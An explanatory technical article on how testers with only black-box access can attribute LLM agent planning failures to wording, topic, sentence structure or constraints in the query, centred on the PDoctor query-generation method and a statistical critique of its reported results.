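# Finding which features of a user's query make an LLM agent plan badly, using only its inputs and outputs

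## What it means to blame a planning failure on the query

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) carries out a request by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A tool is any function that the surrounding software can run for the model, such as a web search, a database update or a payment. The user states the task and its requirements in the user query. The developer writes the standing instructions (the system prompt) and the tool descriptions, and the model receives all of these texts as input. Definitions of "agent" differ. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own and that met other criteria.

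*Testing and Understanding Erroneous Planning in LLM Agents through Synthesized User Inputs* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check the current network speed and fix the problem if the speed is zero. The agent runs a speed test, gets zero, runs a status check, passes the resulting error code to a diagnosis tool and restarts the server that has gone down. This sequence of tool calls, which the user never spelled out, is the agent's plan, and a mistake early in it tends to spoil everything after it.

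A planning failure is a sequence of actions that breaks a requirement of the query or does not reach its goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) measured such failures on 50 tasks written in ordinary language, using a hidden formal model of each task to check whether every action was allowed and whether the goal was reached. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out the whole plan beforehand. When agents acted step by step, and one inapplicable action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. The four models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and old, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best current agents. Success also varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs, which is a reason not to assume that the text a model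 is given explains its failures.

Blaming the query means claiming that the agent would have failed less often if one feature of the text had been different and everything else had stayed the same. A tester checks this claim with a perturbation, a deliberate edit to that one feature, and runs the agent on the resulting counterfactual query. "Failure attribution" often refers instead to finding the step at which a run went wrong. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) uses the term in this second sense. It includes a prompt that supplies the full record of a run along with the correct tool calls, and asks for the index of the faulty step and a category of error. Both kinds of answer can be true of the same run. For example, the agent may have gone wrong at its second tool call, and a phrase in the query may have made that wrong call more likely.

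### A waiter's four tasks

Suppose a restaurant's agent has four tools, one for each of a waiter's tasks: setting the tables (a), briefing the kitchen (b), opening the till (c) and taking orders (d). The query tells the agent to carry out every task exactly once, in an order that meets these requirements:

> Setting the tables comes before briefing the kitchen. Setting the tables comes before opening the till. Opening the till comes before taking orders.

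The form comes from Ji and colleagues, whose program PDoctor writes such queries automatically.

Four tasks allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Task a has to come first, c has to come before d, and b can go anywhere after a. That leaves three valid orders: abcd, acbd and acdb. An agent that picked an order at random would succeed in 3 of 24 cases, or 12.5%.

The oracle is the procedure that decides whether a plan is correct. For this query, it needs the sequence of tool calls and three comparisons: a before b, a before c, and c before d. The end result alone is not enough, because all 24 orders complete all four tasks, including the 21 wrong ones.

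*Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) sorts LLM planning failures into three kinds, all of which can occur in the restaurant. The agent can violate a constraint by taking orders before it opens the till. It can fail to reach the goal because it never briefs the kitchen. Or it can call a tool that doesn't exist, such as one for greeting guests. All three count equally towards the failure rate, but a tester who wants to know why a particular wording causes failures should count them separately.

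### Who has to work from the outside

The restaurant almost certainly does not own the model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use, and 17 relied on closed models. In the accompanying survey of deployed systems, 70% prompted an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights (the numbers learned in training). Practitioners named reliability as their biggest development problem. Nearly all of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

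These developers can change text, tools and the software around the model, and the right choice depends on the cause. If a particular verb causes the bad plans, the developer can rewrite the template or normalise the user's wording before the agent gets it. If the agent fails on a set of requirements however the user phrases them, rewording won't help, and an ordinary scheduling program might order the steps better. Users can only rephrase the request, split it up or do the job themselves.

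Both groups have black-box access, meaning they can set the inputs and observe the outputs and tool calls, but cannot see the model's weights, its activations (internal signals during a run) or the probabilities it assigns to each token (the small pieces of text it produces). Sources differ slightly on where black-box access ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as querying a model through an external interface and observing its outputs, and calls it typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) use the term grey-box access when the provider also returns token probabilities.

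*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "black-box" more strictly. It counts logs and records of tool calls as grey-box evidence, so a firm deploying someone else's model has more than black-box access. The wider use of the term makes more sense for planning failures, because the tool calls are the plan and an oracle cannot work without them.

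Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the provider may update the model without telling outside testers. A tester who runs the original query in March and the edited one in April may therefore be comparing two different models. It is safer to alternate the two versions within the same session.

### Four edits of one query

The waiter's query can change in at least four ways, and each corresponds to a different suspected cause.

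| Edit | The requirements after the edit | Valid orders | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other words | Setting the tables precedes briefing the kitchen. Setting the tables precedes opening the till. Opening the till precedes taking orders. | abcd, acbd, acdb | lexical |
| Another profession | Reading the news wires comes before phoning a source. Reading the news wires comes before booking a photographer. Booking a photographer comes before writing captions. | abcd, acbd, acdb | domain |
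| Rearranged sentences | Opening the till comes before taking orders. Setting the tables comes before opening the till. Setting the tables comes before briefing the kitchen. | abcd, acbd, acdb | sentence-structure |
| Other requirements | Setting the tables comes before briefing the kitchen. Setting the tables comes before opening the till. Taking orders comes before opening the till. | abdc, adbc, adcb, dabc, dacb | logical |

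A lexical cause is a choice of words that makes failure more likely without changing the query's meaning. A domain cause is subject matter, or its vocabulary, that makes failure more likely even though the logic is the same. A sentence-structure cause is the way clauses and sentences are arranged. A logical cause is a set of requirements that the agent tends to fail however they are worded. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that real users paraphrase, reorder constraints and include irrelevant context, so plenty of this variation occurs in ordinary use.

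Changing the words, the profession or the sentence order does not change which abstract plans are valid. For the journalist, a stands for reading the news wires and d for writing captions, but the same three strings of letters are correct. The same oracle can therefore check both versions, and a difference in failure rate cannot come from a change in the rules.

The edit to the requirements is different in kind because it changes the task. It only swaps two phrases in the last sentence and adds no new words, but there are now five valid orders instead of three, so random ordering succeeds 20.8% of the time. An agent could do better on this version just because more answers are correct, so a single comparison is weak evidence for a logical cause. Better evidence would be that the agent keeps failing the original requirements across many wordings, professions and sentence orders, but does well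 on other requirements that are about as hard to meet by chance.

The categories also overlap. Moving from the restaurant to the newsroom changes the vocabulary and the tools along with the subject, since the agent needs a tool for phoning a source. It can also change the usual order of tasks. Waiters normally set the tables before they take orders, and the original requirements happen to match that order. A query that required the reverse would conflict with ordinary practice. Ji and colleagues assume that the tasks in their queries have no such built-in order, and concede that their approach may fail where one conflicts with the stated constraints. Features can also interact, so that a word makes the agent plan badly only in a certain sentence.

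### Failure probability and the effect of an edit

Agents do not behave identically each time they get the same query. The quantity to compare is therefore the failure probability, the share of repeated runs on one query that end in a planning failure. Write p(q) for the failure probability of the original query q and p(q′) for that of the edited query q′. The effect of the edit is the difference:

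effect = p(q′) − p(q)

If the agent fails the waiter's original query in 60% of runs and the reworded one in 20%, the effect of the rewording is −40 percentage points. A positive effect means the edit made the agent fail more often.

Testers need to run each version of a query repeatedly, because a single success after an edit may be due to chance. Suppose an agent fails on a query, then succeeds when the tester replaces "comes before" with "precedes". If the agent fails half the time on either version, the edited query would succeed in half of all trials after a failure on the original, but so would the original if it were run again. Trying one edit after another until something works makes the tester even more likely to blame the wording wrongly.

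This run-to-run variation is large in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks, with ten runs per task in each of twelve configurations. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on about 37% of tasks under identical conditions. On any of those tasks, a chance success on a second run could have been mistaken for the effect of an edit to the query.

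Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate variation between runs. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues still found variation at zero, which they attribute to rounding in floating-point arithmetic, parallel computation and the way servers batch requests. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then led to different solutions.

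Their agents used open-weight models on code, which is quite different from ordering a waiter's tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on customer-service and general-assistant tasks. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and scored its consistency as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied more in the order, which is all the agent has to decide for the waiter's query.

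Five runs are enough to show that an agent is erratic, but too few to measure the effect of most edits. With independent runs and failure probabilities near one half, the standard error of the effect (its typical chance deviation) is √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) for n runs of each version. This is about 32 percentage points for five runs, 22 for ten and 7 for a hundred. Even with a hundred runs of each version, an edit that shifts the failure probability by 10 points will be hard to tell from noise.

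### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An edit to the query can change the agent's plan without making it wrong. For example, the agent might answer the original query with the steps abcd and the reworded one with acdb, when both orders are correct. Even detecting a change requires repeated runs, because the agent may alternate between those two orders on an unchanged query, so we have to compare how often each order appears before and after the edit.

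The difference in failure probabilities shows whether the edit changed how often this agent succeeds on this query over many runs. A clear effect for the waiter's query does not establish that "precedes" is a safer phrase in general. To establish that, the tester would have to make the same replacement in many other queries.

Suppose the agent took orders before it opened the till on Friday evening, and the owner wants to know whether the query's wording caused that particular failure. The true test would be to replay the run with the same chance events and only the wording changed, but black-box access does not allow this. The failure probabilities for the original and edited wordings can only narrow the possible answers.

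Suppose an agent fails in 60 of 100 runs on the original query and 20 of 100 on the reworded one, and that each original run could be paired with its replay on the reworded query. The rewording would have prevented 40 of the 60 original failures if all 20 failures on the reworded query were replays of runs that had originally failed, and all 60 if they were replays of runs that had originally succeeded. The chance that the rewording would have prevented a given failure is therefore between two thirds and one, ignoring sampling error.

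An edit might have no average effect, with 60 of 100 runs failing both before and after it. The same 60 runs might fail both times, in which case the change in wording made no difference to any of them. Or the edit might prevent 40 of the failures and turn all 40 successes into failures. The chance that different wording would have prevented the owner's Friday failure could therefore be anything from zero to two thirds.

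## Generating queries whose correct plans are known

Estimating the effect of an edit can take hundreds of runs, and someone has to judge the plan from each one. Checking a plan for the waiter's query takes only three comparisons, but a person first had to translate its sentences into "a before b", "a before c" and "c before d". With queries collected from real users, a tester would have to do this by hand every time or trust a language model to do it. PDoctor, which Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published in April 2024, instead builds each query from parts whose logical meaning is already recorded, so the oracle exists before the agent runs.

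### A grammar for ordering requirements

PDoctor's basic queries concern only the order of tasks. A small grammar defines which sentences it can build. A query is a paragraph of one or more sentences, and each sentence has either one part or two parts joined by a semicolon or a word such as "and", "but" or "whereas". Each part places one or more tasks before or after others. The grammar has several ways to express the same requirement, for example that the waiter opens the till (c) before taking orders (d):

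| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Verb that gives the order | Opening the till precedes taking orders. |
| Neutral verb and preposition | Opening the till happens before taking orders. |
| Preposition at the front | Before taking orders, opening the till happens. |
| Two clauses | Opening the till happens before taking orders occurs. |
| Relative clause | Setting the tables comes before opening the till, which precedes taking orders. |

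The grammar has 340 possible expansions, not counting differences in how many tasks fill each slot. PDoctor starts from an empty paragraph and chooses among these expansions at random until only slots for keywords and tasks are left. Ji and colleagues call the result a skeleton.

Every ordering keyword in the skeleton has a fixed direction, so PDoctor can derive the requirements without interpreting any English. Each task becomes an integer variable that stands for its position in the plan. The waiter's query becomes:

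a < b, a < c, c < d

Here a, b, c and d take the values 1 to 4, each used once.

The queries can still be ambiguous because the grammar permits a list of tasks followed by a relative clause, as in "Setting the tables comes before briefing the kitchen and opening the till, which happens before taking orders." The last clause could apply only to opening the till or also to briefing the kitchen. PDoctor has to choose one reading, so it may count a reasonable plan as wrong if the agent chose the other.

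### Keeping the requirements possible

Sentences chosen at random can contradict each other. Suppose the waiter's query already has its three sentences and PDoctor drafts a fourth, "Taking orders precedes setting the tables." This adds d < a, but the earlier sentences imply a < c < d, so no order satisfies all four.

PDoctor avoids this by adding one sentence at a time. It combines the requirements of each draft sentence with those it has already accepted, and passes them all to Z3, a constraint solver (a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions). If a solution exists, PDoctor keeps the sentence. Otherwise it tries another draft. It stops when the paragraph reaches its maximum length or when a set number of drafts for the same sentence have failed. For one batch of 843 queries, PDoctor called Z3 about 100,000 times, which took 25 seconds in total.

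Without this check, the tester would record failures that no agent could have avoided. Agents seldom detect that a task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks, and their systems identified them as unsolvable in only 8.9% of attempts.

The solver does not check whether a new sentence already follows from the other requirements. It would accept "Setting the tables precedes taking orders", although the other requirements already imply a < d. Two queries with the same number of sentences can therefore differ a lot in difficulty. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes a later generator that rules out such redundancy and adds only constraints that make the shortest correct plan longer.

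### Fifty professions and tools that do nothing

PDoctor then fills the slots with words. Each keyword slot has about seven alternatives on average. To get the tasks, Ji and colleagues asked a language model for 50 typical jobs across a range of industries, then for 20 daily activities for each job. All the tasks in a query come from the same job. Changing the keywords or the job doesn't change the integer constraints, and PDoctor later uses this to look for the causes of failures.

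For every task, PDoctor creates a mock tool with a matching name and description. The tool for opening the till, for example, only writes the task's identifier to a log file and returns a message that the task is done. The agent can't tell that the tool is a mock, because it receives only the tool's name, description and return message, not its code.

After the run, PDoctor reads the order of the calls from the log, so it does not need to parse the agent's written answer, which might be in any format. If the log contains acbd, then a = 1, c = 2, b = 3 and d = 4, and all three requirements hold. If it contains cabd, then c = 1 and a = 2, which breaks a < c. PDoctor checks these requirements instead of comparing the plan with a reference answer. That comparison would be misleading here because abcd and acdb are both correct but match only in the first position.

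Ji and colleagues kept the tasks and tools this simple so that they could attribute any failure solely to planning, but a failure can also come from misreading the query. Their alternatives for "after" include "behind", which can produce sentences such as "Taking orders happens behind opening the till." An agent that misunderstands this sentence will call the tools in the wrong order, and the log will look the same as if it had understood the sentence and planned badly.

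### What the tests found in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Ji and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). ReAct uses examples in the prompt to show the model how to call a tool. OpenAI Tools and OpenAI Assistant rely on function calling, for which OpenAI had specifically trained the models. They set the temperature to zero except in OpenAI Assistant, which did not offer the setting. Each of the six agents worked through random queries with three to five tasks for one hour:

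| Framework | Wrong plans with GPT-3.5 | Wrong plans with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 519 of 843 (62%) | 47 of 160 (29%) |
| OpenAI Tools | 635 of 1,168 (54%) | 32 of 144 (22%) |
| OpenAI Assistant | 179 of 327 (55%) | 40 of 111 (36%) |

The models clearly differ, but the ranking of the frameworks is less clear. Each agent received its own random queries, and the agents using GPT-4 were slow and completed few of them. With GPT-4, the 7-percentage-point gap between ReAct and OpenAI Tools is only about 1.4 standard errors.

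In a second experiment, each agent received 1,600 queries with two to nine tasks. Success fell below 20% at about four tasks with GPT-3.5 and about eight with GPT-4. Ji and colleagues treat 20% as the limit of an agent's planning ability, but that rate is harder to reach by guessing on longer queries. A guess would be right half the time with two tasks, but it is much less likely to meet all the requirements with eight, which have 40,320 possible orders.

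Within those limits, over 98% of the errors with GPT-4 were order errors, in which the agent called the tools but broke an ordering requirement. Agents rarely skipped a task, except for ReAct with GPT-3.5, where skipped tasks made up 8% of errors. Few other mistakes were possible because the tools took no arguments and never failed. Bad ordering was also the main problem in a more demanding setting. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had models write out a complete plan, 89% of the failed plans contained an action that was not allowed at that point.

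These error rates are outdated because they come from November 2023 model versions, and there appears to be no published rerun of PDoctor on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer evidence is from *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on writing complete plans in 22 subject areas. GPT-4o got 19.5% of them right and GPT-5 got 74.5%. Logic errors, which include bad ordering and missing prerequisites, occurred in 36.4% of GPT-4o's plans and 6.3% of GPT-5's. A language model graded the plans against reference solutions, so the percentages include its mistakes, but grading errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Current agents would probably do much better than GPT-4 on queries with three to five tasks, so a tester today would need longer queries to collect enough failures.

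### Adding a clock

PDoctor has an extended version in which every task takes time. The agent has to pass a start time to each tool, and only learns how long the task took from the tool's reply. Suppose the waiter must set the tables before opening the till, and must finish opening the till by 12:00. Setting the tables takes two hours and opening the till takes one. Each task now needs two variables:

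- a_end − a_start = 2
- c_end − c_start = 1
- a_end ≤ c_start
- c_end ≤ 12

The waiter therefore has to start on the tables by 9:00. An agent that starts at 10:00 learns that it will finish at noon, too late to open the till on time. Its instructions are to ask for a restart in this situation and adjust the plan.

All the agents did much worse on this version. With GPT-3.5, success was below 20% at three tasks, and ReAct failed even with two. With GPT-4, success dropped sharply beyond four tasks. About two thirds of GPT-4's errors in OpenAI Tools and OpenAI Assistant were order errors, and most of the rest were wrong start times. One agent scheduled a hairdresser's colouring job for 8:00, although the previous task ran from 10:00 to noon. In ReAct with GPT-4, 64% of the errors were failed tool calls.

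The clock makes the queries more realistic, but the agent now has to format arguments, remember replies and revise its plan as well as order the tasks. If an edit to a timed query changes the failure probability, the tester has more possible explanations to rule out.

### Could a language model write the queries?

PDoctor builds its sentences from a grammar, although they are stiff and it would be simpler to have a language model write natural-sounding queries from the requirements. Ji and colleagues tried this simpler method with GPT-4, ten times for each number of tasks from two to five, and compared each text with the requirements by hand. Every text with two or three tasks matched, as did eight of the ten with four tasks, but none with five did. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise rate, since a model that succeeded a quarter of the time would still fail all ten times in about one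 experiment in 18. The results were still bad enough to justify using a grammar in 2024.

That argument is probably weaker now. In *TCP*, Ding, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a script to generate scheduling problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn them into conversations between colleagues. Gemini then compared each conversation with the original problem and flagged 43 of 600 (about 7%), which the researchers reviewed and revised. Five people later solved 50 of the finished problems from the conversations alone, and all their answers matched the script's. Each problem had only three tasks, a size that GPT-4 had also handled, although these problems also included durations, breaks and time zones. Gemini may also have missed some of its own mistakes.

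Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used GPT-5 to write task descriptions from their formal models. They checked the texts by hand but do not rule out translation errors. None of GPT-4's texts had matched for ordering queries with five tasks. Neither project repeated that comparison with five or more tasks, so it is not known whether current models would do better.

Even a low error rate is a problem when testing the effect of wording. Suppose a model rewords 100 queries and drops a requirement from seven of them. An agent that follows the new text faithfully may break the missing requirement, and the oracle, which still contains it, will record a planning failure. The rewording could then appear to raise the failure probability by up to 7 percentage points. A grammar is safer for this purpose, even if its sentences are less natural.

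### What the simplification costs

In PDoctor's queries, each task corresponds to exactly one tool, so the agent never has to work out which steps a goal requires. An agent could order the waiter's four tasks correctly and still not know what "get the restaurant ready for dinner" involves. Ji and colleagues deliberately left out breaking goals into steps, because it depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. But their opening example, in which the user wants the network fixed if its speed is zero, falls outside the grammar because it contains a condition and requires the agent to find the steps itself.

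PDoctor assumes that the tasks have no customary sequence, so its oracle accepts a plan in which the waiter briefs the kitchen after taking orders, unless a sentence in the query forbids it. The mock tools also accept tasks in any sequence, and they return the same confirmation whether the agent is right or wrong. In a real restaurant, taking orders before opening the till might trigger an error message, and the agent could correct itself. The lack of such messages makes the test harder than real use, but tools that always work make it easier, so PDoctor's error rates are a poor guide to how often deployed agents fail.

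Later generators remove some of these restrictions. *ToolSpace* (2026) starts from a working chain of tool calls and has a language model describe the task without naming the tools or giving their order. The agent has to find the steps, and a script checks the final state, some intermediate states and the required outputs. The generator keeps a task only if rerunning the original chain passes every check. That filter alone would not catch a description that leaves out a requirement, so the difficulty with model-written text returns.

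*Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) generates new functions for each test and gives them random names, which removes most clues about the order in which such functions are usually called. The tester controls the number of functions, the length of the dependency chains and the number of irrelevant functions. The correct order follows from the dependencies between functions, not from the user's sentences, so the method is less suited to finding which sentences cause failures.

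Mantenoglou and colleagues' generator is closer to PDoctor because it also produces text from templates and checks plans automatically. Its tasks take place in small simulated worlds with their own rules, such as having to face a box before picking it up. The text is even stiffer than PDoctor's and includes requirements such as that a certain expression must hold in every state. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, found the shortest valid plan for 76% of block-stacking problems with one constraint, 26% with five and none with ten. But the constraints were chosen to lengthen the plans, so the decline may be due as much to plan length as to the number of constraints.

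How the requirements are arranged can matter even when the number of tasks stays the same. On Ding and colleagues' three-task problems, the models they analysed did best when the tasks formed a single chain, and worse when two people could work at the same time. OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall, with 81% correct.

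## Changing words, then topic, then sentence structure

PDoctor can replace a query's keywords, profession or sentences while keeping its requirements, so Ji and colleagues also use it to look for the causes of individual failures. It starts from a query that the agent got wrong and makes progressively larger edits until the agent produces a correct plan. It then records the last kind of edit as the root cause.

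### The procedure

Suppose the agent failed the waiter's query because it opened the till before setting the tables. PDoctor would take these steps:

1. Run the unchanged query up to three more times. If any of these plans is correct, the cause is "Probability", meaning that the failure was random.
2. Replace words in the original query, such as "comes before" with "precedes", and run the result once. Try up to K such replacements. If any plan is correct, the cause is "Terminal", after the grammatical term for the slots that PDoctor fills with text.
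3. Move the original query to another profession and run it once. Try up to K professions. If any plan is correct, the cause is "Topic".
4. Generate a new query with different sentences from the same requirements. If the plan is correct, the cause is "Structure".
5. If the agent still fails, the cause is "Constraint", meaning that the agent is prone to fail this set of requirements.

Apart from "Probability", the labels correspond to lexical, domain, sentence-structure and logical causes. Ji and colleagues do not give the value of K. They look for only one cause per failure because they think searching for several would make the real one harder to identify.

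### What the labels looked like

For each of their six agents, Ji and colleagues randomly sampled 100 failures on queries within the agent's planning limit, and PDoctor labelled them. They repeated this for the timed queries with GPT-4 only, because GPT-3.5 could barely solve those.

| Agent | Probability | Terminal | Topic | Structure | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-3.5 | 19% | 50% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
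| OpenAI Tools, GPT-3.5 | 8% | 42% | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| OpenAI Assistant, GPT-3.5 | 27% | 28% | 15% | 18% | 12% |
| ReAct, GPT-4 | 19% | 44% | 14% | 18% | 5% |
| OpenAI Tools, GPT-4 | 15% | 37% | 23% | 17% | 8% |
| OpenAI Assistant, GPT-4 | 28% | 30% | 14% | 17% | 11% |
| ReAct, GPT-4, timed | 8% | 22% | 11% | 14% | 45% |
| OpenAI Tools, GPT-4, timed | 25% | 32% | 12% | 8% | 23% |
| OpenAI Assistant, GPT-4, timed | 23% | 22% | 11% | 5% | 39% |

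On the untimed queries, "Terminal" was the most common label for every agent and "Constraint" was usually rare. Ji and colleagues conclude that changing the text of a prompt can make agents plan better or worse. They also find that the percentages differ less between models than between frameworks, and infer that the framework affects the cause more than the model does. They attribute the rise in "Constraint" on the timed queries to agents having to revise the plan during the run and handle several kinds of requirement at once.

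Some of the difference between frameworks probably comes from temperature. OpenAI Assistant, the only framework that did not run at temperature zero, has the highest share of failures labeled "Probability" on untimed queries with both models. Each of these failures is one fewer for the other columns. For this framework, "Terminal" leads "Probability" by only one or two failures out of 100, far too few to rank them.

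### How chance alone can produce the labels

PDoctor runs the unchanged query three times but may try many different wordings, and each attempt gives the agent another chance to succeed by luck. The following calculation, which is not from Ji and colleagues, shows how large this effect can be.

Suppose the agent's failure probability is p whatever the words, profession or sentences, all runs are independent, and PDoctor makes up to K attempts at each of the three editing stages. The expected shares are:

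- Probability: 1 − p³
- Terminal: p³ × (1 − p^K)
- Topic: p^(3+K) × (1 − p^K)
- Structure: p^(3+2K) × (1 − p^K)
- Constraint: p^(3+3K)

With p = 0.9 and K = 10, at least one of the three reruns succeeds 27% of the time. In the other 73% of cases, PDoctor tries ten wordings, and at least one succeeds 65% of the time. PDoctor therefore attributes 47% of all failures to "terminal" even though no wording is better than any other.

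| | Probability | Terminal | Topic | Structure | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance only, p = 0.9, K = 10 | 27% | 47% | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| Reported for ReAct, GPT-3.5 | 19% | 50% | 18% | 9% | 4% |

These values of p and K are illustrative. A failure probability of 90% is well above the 62% of random queries that this agent failed, although a sample of failures will contain a higher proportion of hard queries. The match means that chance could explain the reported percentages, though words may still have an effect.

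The conclusion depends heavily on the missing value of K. OpenAI Assistant with GPT-3.5 is a useful example because its temperature was not set to zero, so its reruns should be closer to independent. Three unchanged runs produced a correct plan for 27 of the 100 failures, about what we would expect if each run had a 10% chance of success. Replacing words then worked for 28 of the remaining 73, or 38%. If K was 1, the new wordings did almost four times as well as an unchanged run, which would be good evidence for a lexical cause. If K was 5, we would expect about 41% by chance alone.

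### Success at each stage

The percentages are also misleading because the later edits only get the failures that the earlier ones left over. It is more informative to ask how often each kind of edit worked when PDoctor tried it. Adding up the six untimed samples gives:

| Edit | Failures that reached this stage | Correct plan found | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other words | 484 | 231 | 48% |
| Another profession | 253 | 106 | 42% |
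| New sentences | 147 | 94 | 64% |

Changing the words succeeded only slightly more often than changing the topic to another profession. "Terminal" is more than twice as common as "Topic" mostly because PDoctor tries changing words first. Changing the sentence structure had the highest success rate, both overall and for each of the six agents.

This last rise in the success rate, 22 percentage points or more than four standard errors, is hard to attribute to chance. If no edit made any difference and every stage allowed the same number of attempts, the rate should stay level or fall, because the queries that reach the later stages are the ones the agent fails most persistently.

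In the pseudocode, the loop for new sentences is supposed to run up to K times, but it returns "Constraint" after the first failed attempt. The accompanying description also mentions only one new query. If the program worked this way, the result is more surprising, because a single new query succeeded 64% of the time on requirements that the agent had repeatedly failed. The chance calculation above would then give "Structure" only 1% and "Constraint" 8%, which would no longer fit the reported figures.

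So the best evidence of an effect in these results is for sentence structure, not words. But PDoctor's grammar permits ambiguous relative clauses, which could also explain this result. If the agent and the oracle read such a clause differently, the agent's plan will still count as wrong after the wording or the profession is changed, because neither edit changes the clause. A new query probably won't contain the same ambiguity. Some of the "Structure" failures may therefore be reasonable plans that the oracle rejected. A person could check this by reading the 94 original queries.

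### "Constraint" as the label for what is left

PDoctor never tests a logical cause directly. It assigns "Constraint" when none of the other changes has worked, so the label also covers failures unrelated to the requirements.

On the timed queries, for example, most of ReAct's errors with GPT-4 were failed tool calls, which changing the query's words or sentences is unlikely to fix. ReAct also had the highest share of "Constraint" failures, at 45%, which may be partly due to its trouble with tools that need a start time.

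A higher failure probability by itself also increases the share of "Constraint" failures. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.975 in the chance calculation, with K still at 10, changes the expected shares to 7%, 21%, 16%, 12% and 43%. The reported shares for ReAct on the timed queries were 8%, 22%, 11%, 14% and 45%. The clock made the task harder, and any other source of difficulty would also have led PDoctor to find more "Constraint" failures.

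To test for a logical cause, the tester needs to compare sets of requirements. The tester could generate 50 queries from the requirements of a "Constraint" failure and 50 from another set with the same number of tasks and valid orders. If the agent fails much more often on queries from the first set, those requirements are a plausible cause. PDoctor already has everything needed to do this.

### The difficult professions

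Ji and colleagues also counted which professions caused the most errors. With GPT-3.5, the waiter caused six errors, the computer programmer five, and the physical therapist, marketing manager and stockbroker four each. With GPT-4, the graphic designer caused five, and the electrician, human resources manager, journalist and video game designer four each. GPT-3.5 made no errors for 19 of the 50 professions, and GPT-4 made none for 16. They suggest that the agents may be unfamiliar with some of the topics.

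We should expect some professions to have no errors even if all 50 are equally difficult. The "Topic" percentages add up to 55 failures for GPT-3.5 and 51 for GPT-4. If each failure falls on a profession at random, the expected number of professions with none is 50 × (49/50)^55, or about 16, for GPT-3.5 and about 18 for GPT-4. The reported numbers, 19 and 16, are close to these.

The top of the list doesn't fit chance as well. For each model, random assignment would give only about one profession with four or more errors, but there were at least five. Some professions may have been harder, or PDoctor may have generated more queries about them. We can't tell which, because the counts don't come with the number of queries for each profession.

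GPT-4's counts are also odd. The top five professions account for 21 of the 51 failures and 16 professions have none, which leaves 30 failures for the other 29 professions, so 28 of them had exactly one failure and one had two. Chance or a gradual range of difficulty would produce a much less even spread. The counts and the percentages may come from different sets of failures.

Even if the professions do differ, unfamiliarity is not a convincing explanation, because a language model has probably been trained on more text about computer programming than about almost any other job. For the waiter, a conflict between the query and the usual order of work seems at least as likely an explanation. A tester could separate the two by comparing, within one profession, queries that follow the usual order with queries that reverse it.

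### Edits that change several things

Moving the waiter's query to a newsroom changes the vocabulary and the tools along with the subject. If the agent then succeeds, "topic" is too broad an explanation, because the reason could be the subject matter, one awkward phrase in the original, two tool names that were easy to confuse, or the usual order of the tasks.

The other edits may also be less specific than their labels. PDoctor's slots hold tasks as well as keywords, and the pseudocode returns a new set of tools after replacing words. This suggests that a "Terminal" edit can swap one of the waiter's tasks for another, which would change more than the wording. The "Structure" edit also returns new tools and starts only from the requirements, so it may change the words and the profession along with the sentence structure. That could be another reason for its high success rate.

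A tester can avoid some of this by changing fewer things at once. To test keywords, the tester keeps every task and tool name fixed. To test tool names, the tester renames the tools and leaves the query unchanged. Subject matter is harder to isolate because changing it also changes the vocabulary, but the tester can use several sets of tasks from each profession and see whether the difference persists.

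### Repeating a query at temperature zero

The chance calculation assumed that reruns are independent, but at temperature zero an agent is more likely to repeat its first mistake. Any edit changes the text the model continues, so even an irrelevant edit may change the result. Three unchanged runs are therefore a poor indication of what would happen after an irrelevant edit.

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, measured both kinds of variation on 150 tasks in which a model must call the right functions with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times at temperature zero. Llama 3.1 8B switched between success and failure on one task, Llama 3.3 70B on three and Gemini 3.5 Flash on four. They then made four edits that kept the meaning, such as removing extra whitespace or adding a general instruction to use the tools when needed. Average accuracy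 hardly changed, but the models succeeded on slightly different tasks.

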